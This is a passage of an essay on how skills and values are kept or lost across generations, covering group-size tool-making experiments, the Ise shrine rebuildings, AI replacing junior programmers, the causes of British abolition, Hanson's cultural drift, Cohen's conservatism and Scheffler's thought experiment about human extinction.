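Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 with a computer game. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After a demonstration, each player had 15 rounds to draw either an arrowhead or the harder fishing net. The game scored every design, and players could see their teammates' designs and scores before trying again. Most players did worse than the demonstration at first, but those in groups of 8 and 16 ended up matching or beating it.

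By the last round, the net had died out in 8 of the 15 pairs, which were drawing only arrowheads. It had also died out in 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight, and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and claimed that larger groups had really done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a player on his own would have had an 80% chance of drawing only arrowheads, and so losing the net. If players had acted independently, a pair would have lost the net 64% of the time (0.8²) and a group of sixteen only 3% of the time (0.8^16). The actual results were close to these figures. Larger groups therefore seem to have kept the net mainly because they contained more people who might keep it, with little sign that being in a large group made each player better at it. Having more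 people may be enough to preserve a skill. FORRT's *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* lists one later replication attempt, in 2018, which succeeded.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether having more people to copy helps. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which people learned tasks such as tying complex knots much better when they could watch five others instead of one. But Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite when 543 students made paper planes. After eight rounds, planes flew 1.2 metres further when each student saw one plane from the previous round, but showed no clear improvement when each saw two or four.

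The rules may explain the difference. Muthukrishna's participants could pick the best person and ignore the rest, while the plane-makers had to look at every plane, including the bad ones. Fay and colleagues suspect that this was too much to remember, and the plane-makers did copy less accurately when they saw more planes. More teachers are useful, then, if learners can tell which one to copy. It may also help if people don't all copy the same one. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that large groups produced the most complex inventions when their members were only partly connected.

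### Rebuilding a shrine every 20 years

Carpenters in Japan have kept an ancient way of building alive by rebuilding the halls of the Ise shrine about every 20 years. They build the new halls on an empty plot beside the old ones. Priests carry the sacred objects across, and workers take the old halls apart. The first rebuilding was in 690 and the 62nd in 2013. Craftspeople also make new swords, textiles and other treasures each time.

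The 20-year interval lets a carpenter help with one rebuilding at 20, take charge of part of the next at 40, and advise on a third at 60. If the halls had been made of stone and stood for centuries, nobody would have needed to know how to build them. Far fewer than 1,670 people work on the shrine, but they can measure the old halls next door, and older colleagues correct their mistakes. In Henrich's terms, α is small, so a few learners are enough.

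Even this arrangement broke down in the fifteenth century, when civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than 120 years. Historians think some details changed when it resumed. The 2013 rebuilding cost more than 50 billion yen, so a country could protect only a few skills this way.

Most skills take less effort to keep alive, because people need them for their jobs. Junior programmers, for example, fix small faults for some years before they can be trusted with a large system. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that firms are putting this training at risk by using AI in place of junior staff. Firms save money immediately, but the shortage of experienced people appears years later. No single firm has much reason to prevent the shortage, since a rival can hire away anyone it trains.

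Rohde's evidence for this is mostly indirect, and he describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis, not a new empirical study. He cites Salesforce's statement that AI had reduced its need to hire engineers. He also cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The trial is a good reason to distrust impressions of how much AI helps. But it tested the tools of early 2025 on people who were already experts, so it can't show whether today's juniors will become experts. To find out, researchers would have to follow firms that stopped hiring juniors and similar firms that didn't, perhaps for ten years. The loss of experts would matter much less if AI could eventually do their work without anyone checking it.

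### Why Britain abolished slavery

Values spread partly as skills do, since children copy their parents and the people they admire. But values are harder to test, because a learner can't check whether her idea of honour is better than her grandmother's the way she can check whether a net catches fish. A society's values can also change without anyone changing their mind, if young people think differently from the old people they replace. But when support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from about a tenth of adults in 1988 to nearly half in 2010, the sociologist Dawn Baunach found that this was mostly because people changed their minds, and less because older people died.

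It is harder to say why people change their minds, or whether they would have done so anyway. Historians have argued about this most in the case of slavery, which existed in most farming societies for thousands of years and hardly anyone now defends. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the enslaved people in most of its colonies.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation for the end of British slavery. He argued that the Caribbean sugar islands had been in decline since American independence, and that British manufacturers wanted free trade instead of protection for expensive colonial sugar. Slavery had helped to build British industry, and once industry no longer depended on it, moral objections could prevail. On this view, near-term interests would have ended slavery sooner or later, whoever campaigned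 against it.

Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977). He showed that the islands' share of British trade was at least as large just before 1807 as before the American war, and that the slave trade was still profitable. Ending slavery was also expensive. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the whole effort, including naval patrols and higher sugar prices, cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year for 60 years.

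If profit didn't end slavery, perhaps particular people did. Christopher Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without acting, and that the American war changed this. Colonists and Britons accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain lost, some Britons saw opposing the slave trade as a way to restore their country's moral standing. Quakers had already begun to organise. Brown thinks that if the American colonies had stayed in the empire, mainland and Caribbean planters would have formed a much stronger lobby, and reformers might have kept quiet for fear of dividing the empire.

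Building on Brown's work, MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that without the British abolitionist campaign, slavery could plausibly still be legal and common in a world with modern technology. He points to the Netherlands, which was rich and commercial but had no comparable popular movement and kept slavery in its colonies until 1863. Industrialization doesn't prevent forced labor either, since Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work in its factories. Britain also pressed many of the countries that abolished slavery after it did, so their decisions are weaker evidence of an inevitable trend than they seem.

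Still, the campaign was not the only route to freedom. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti freed themselves by a revolt that began in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, though Napoleon restored it in 1802. Economic growth may also have mattered in a way Williams did not stress. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, which would hardly have been possible without cheap print, good roads and growing towns. Growth could have made a campaign of this kind likely without settling whether or when one would succeed. There is strong evidence against Williams's explanation, but much weaker evidence that slavery would have survived until now without the campaign, because nobody can observe that alternative history.

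### Hanson's worry about modern culture

Campaigners against slavery changed their society's values for the better, but Robin Hanson fears that most changes this fast are for the worse, at least for a society's chances of survival. He argues that for most of history there were many small, poor cultures, and any whose customs left it unable to feed or defend itself soon collapsed or copied its neighbours. Now there are a few huge cultures, which are rich and mostly at peace, so a bad custom can last a long time. Activists and fashions also change customs faster than before. Hanson calls the result cultural drift.

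A simple calculation shows why weak selection could matter. Suppose a custom moves one step at random each generation, towards or away from what helps a society survive. After 100 generations, it will typically be about 10 steps from where it began. If selection also removes a tenth of that distance each generation, the custom will typically stay within two or three steps of where it began.

Hanson's main evidence is the birth rate, which is now too low in most countries to replace the population. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the last, and after ten generations, births fall below 2% of their starting number. He expects closed, fertile groups such as the Amish to grow, and thinks much of what he values, including open inquiry, could disappear with the societies that practised it. Firms still fail often enough for selection to work on them, so he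 would let markets run far more of life. For example, investors might pay parents to have children in return for a share of what the children later earn.

One objection is that a custom can help a society survive without being good. Hanson accepts that war drove much of the selection among farming societies, and this selection favoured obedience and conquest. If rejecting slavery made a society slightly weaker, the rejection would count as drift in his sense, but we should still want to keep it. His market-based remedy has the same weakness, because markets reward what people will pay for, which is how factory farms spread.

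Another objection is that people don't change their customs at random. Women with schooling and contraception often choose to have fewer children because they want to do other things with their lives. Societies can also abandon bad customs before those customs destroy them. Governments can notice falling birth rates and try remedies, and other countries can copy whichever remedy works. So far none has worked very well, which supports Hanson's argument. But birth rates are only one case, and they began to fall in France before 1800, when Europe was still poor and often at war. To show that modern culture is drifting in general, Hanson would need to find other customs that have become harmful in the same way.

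### Keeping what already exists

Both Hanson and the abolitionists judge a custom by its effects. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we also have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Someone who would burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one cares only about how much value a painting has. Cohen thought it more natural to value the painting itself. He was a socialist, and he complained that right-wing governments often destroy old and valuable things for profit.

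Cohen did not oppose all change. If a town hall were worth 100 and architects could replace it with one worth 105, he would keep the old one, but he could accept its loss for something vastly better. He named no exact threshold, which creates a difficulty when small improvements add up. A town that rebuilt its hall 15 times, each time making it 5% better, would end up with one worth about 208. A town that refused each improvement would still have the hall worth 100, even though it might have accepted the final building if offered it at the start. Cohen could reply that the first town destroyed 15 good buildings along the way. He and his critics disagree about whether that destruction is a loss beyond what the numbers measure.

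The argument matters for the long-run future because people could one day replace almost anything. If Cohen is right, a future in which people replaced each language, forest and kind of animal with a slightly better one would be worse than we would judge by adding up the value of everything in it. The same would be true if somebody replaced humanity with slightly happier beings.

Some beautiful things depend on injustice. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Italian families had boys castrated to preserve their high voices, and Handel wrote some of his greatest roles for these singers. Cohen said that he was not conservative about justice, so he could agree that the practice had to end. I think some readers of Cohen would say that the singing was still a real good, though the boys' injuries far outweighed it. They would find this a better answer than saying that beauty which requires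 maiming a child gives no reason to preserve it. It would explain why musicians can be glad the practice ended and still try to recover some of its sound by having women and countertenors sing the old roles.

Milder cases are harder to settle. For centuries, English cathedrals trained only boys for their choirs, which was unfair to girls but produced music that many people loved. In 1991 Salisbury Cathedral founded a separate choir for girls and kept the one for boys. In a case like this, Cohen's argument is a reason to choose the remedy that destroys least.

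It also gives privileged people a convenient excuse. Slave owners in the American South praised the grace of their way of life, which came at the expense of enslaved people who had no say in it. Cohen's principle applies only to things that really are valuable, but it includes no method for deciding which things those are.

### If nobody came after us

Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, started from how people would feel if nobody were left to inherit anything. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but people have become infertile, so no more children will be born.

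Scheffler thinks that if we learned humanity would soon die out, most of us would be deeply distressed and would lose interest in much of what we now do. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take 50 years to help patients. People might also care less about reforming a government, writing history or composing music, because these belong to traditions that they expect others to continue. He thinks we would react this way even if humanity died out because everyone became infertile, in which case we and everyone we love would live as long as before. Yet we go on working now, knowing that we ourselves will die. So he argues that the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us in some ways than our own survival.

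If he is right, many near-term aims depend on a long future. The researcher may think only about this year's experiment, but she would not find it worth doing if she expected there to be no patients after her. People with no interest in the distant future would then have a selfish reason to prevent human extinction.

Scheffler offers this as a conjecture about human psychology and cites no experiment that could confirm it. Susan Wolf, in a reply in the same book, suggests that people facing the end might comfort one another and go on making music for those still alive. She also asks why we aren't already troubled by the certainty that humanity will eventually die out. Harry Frankfurt, in another reply, points out that friendship and many pleasures would keep their value even if no one came after us. These replies seem right about playing music with friends but less convincing about cancer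 research.

Even if Scheffler is right, the concern he describes gives us little reason to want a trillion more people in other galaxies, because a few billion on one planet could continue our research and our music. Those successors would also have to care about some of the things we care about. A composer who learned that people in 2200 would have no interest in music might not take much comfort from their existence.
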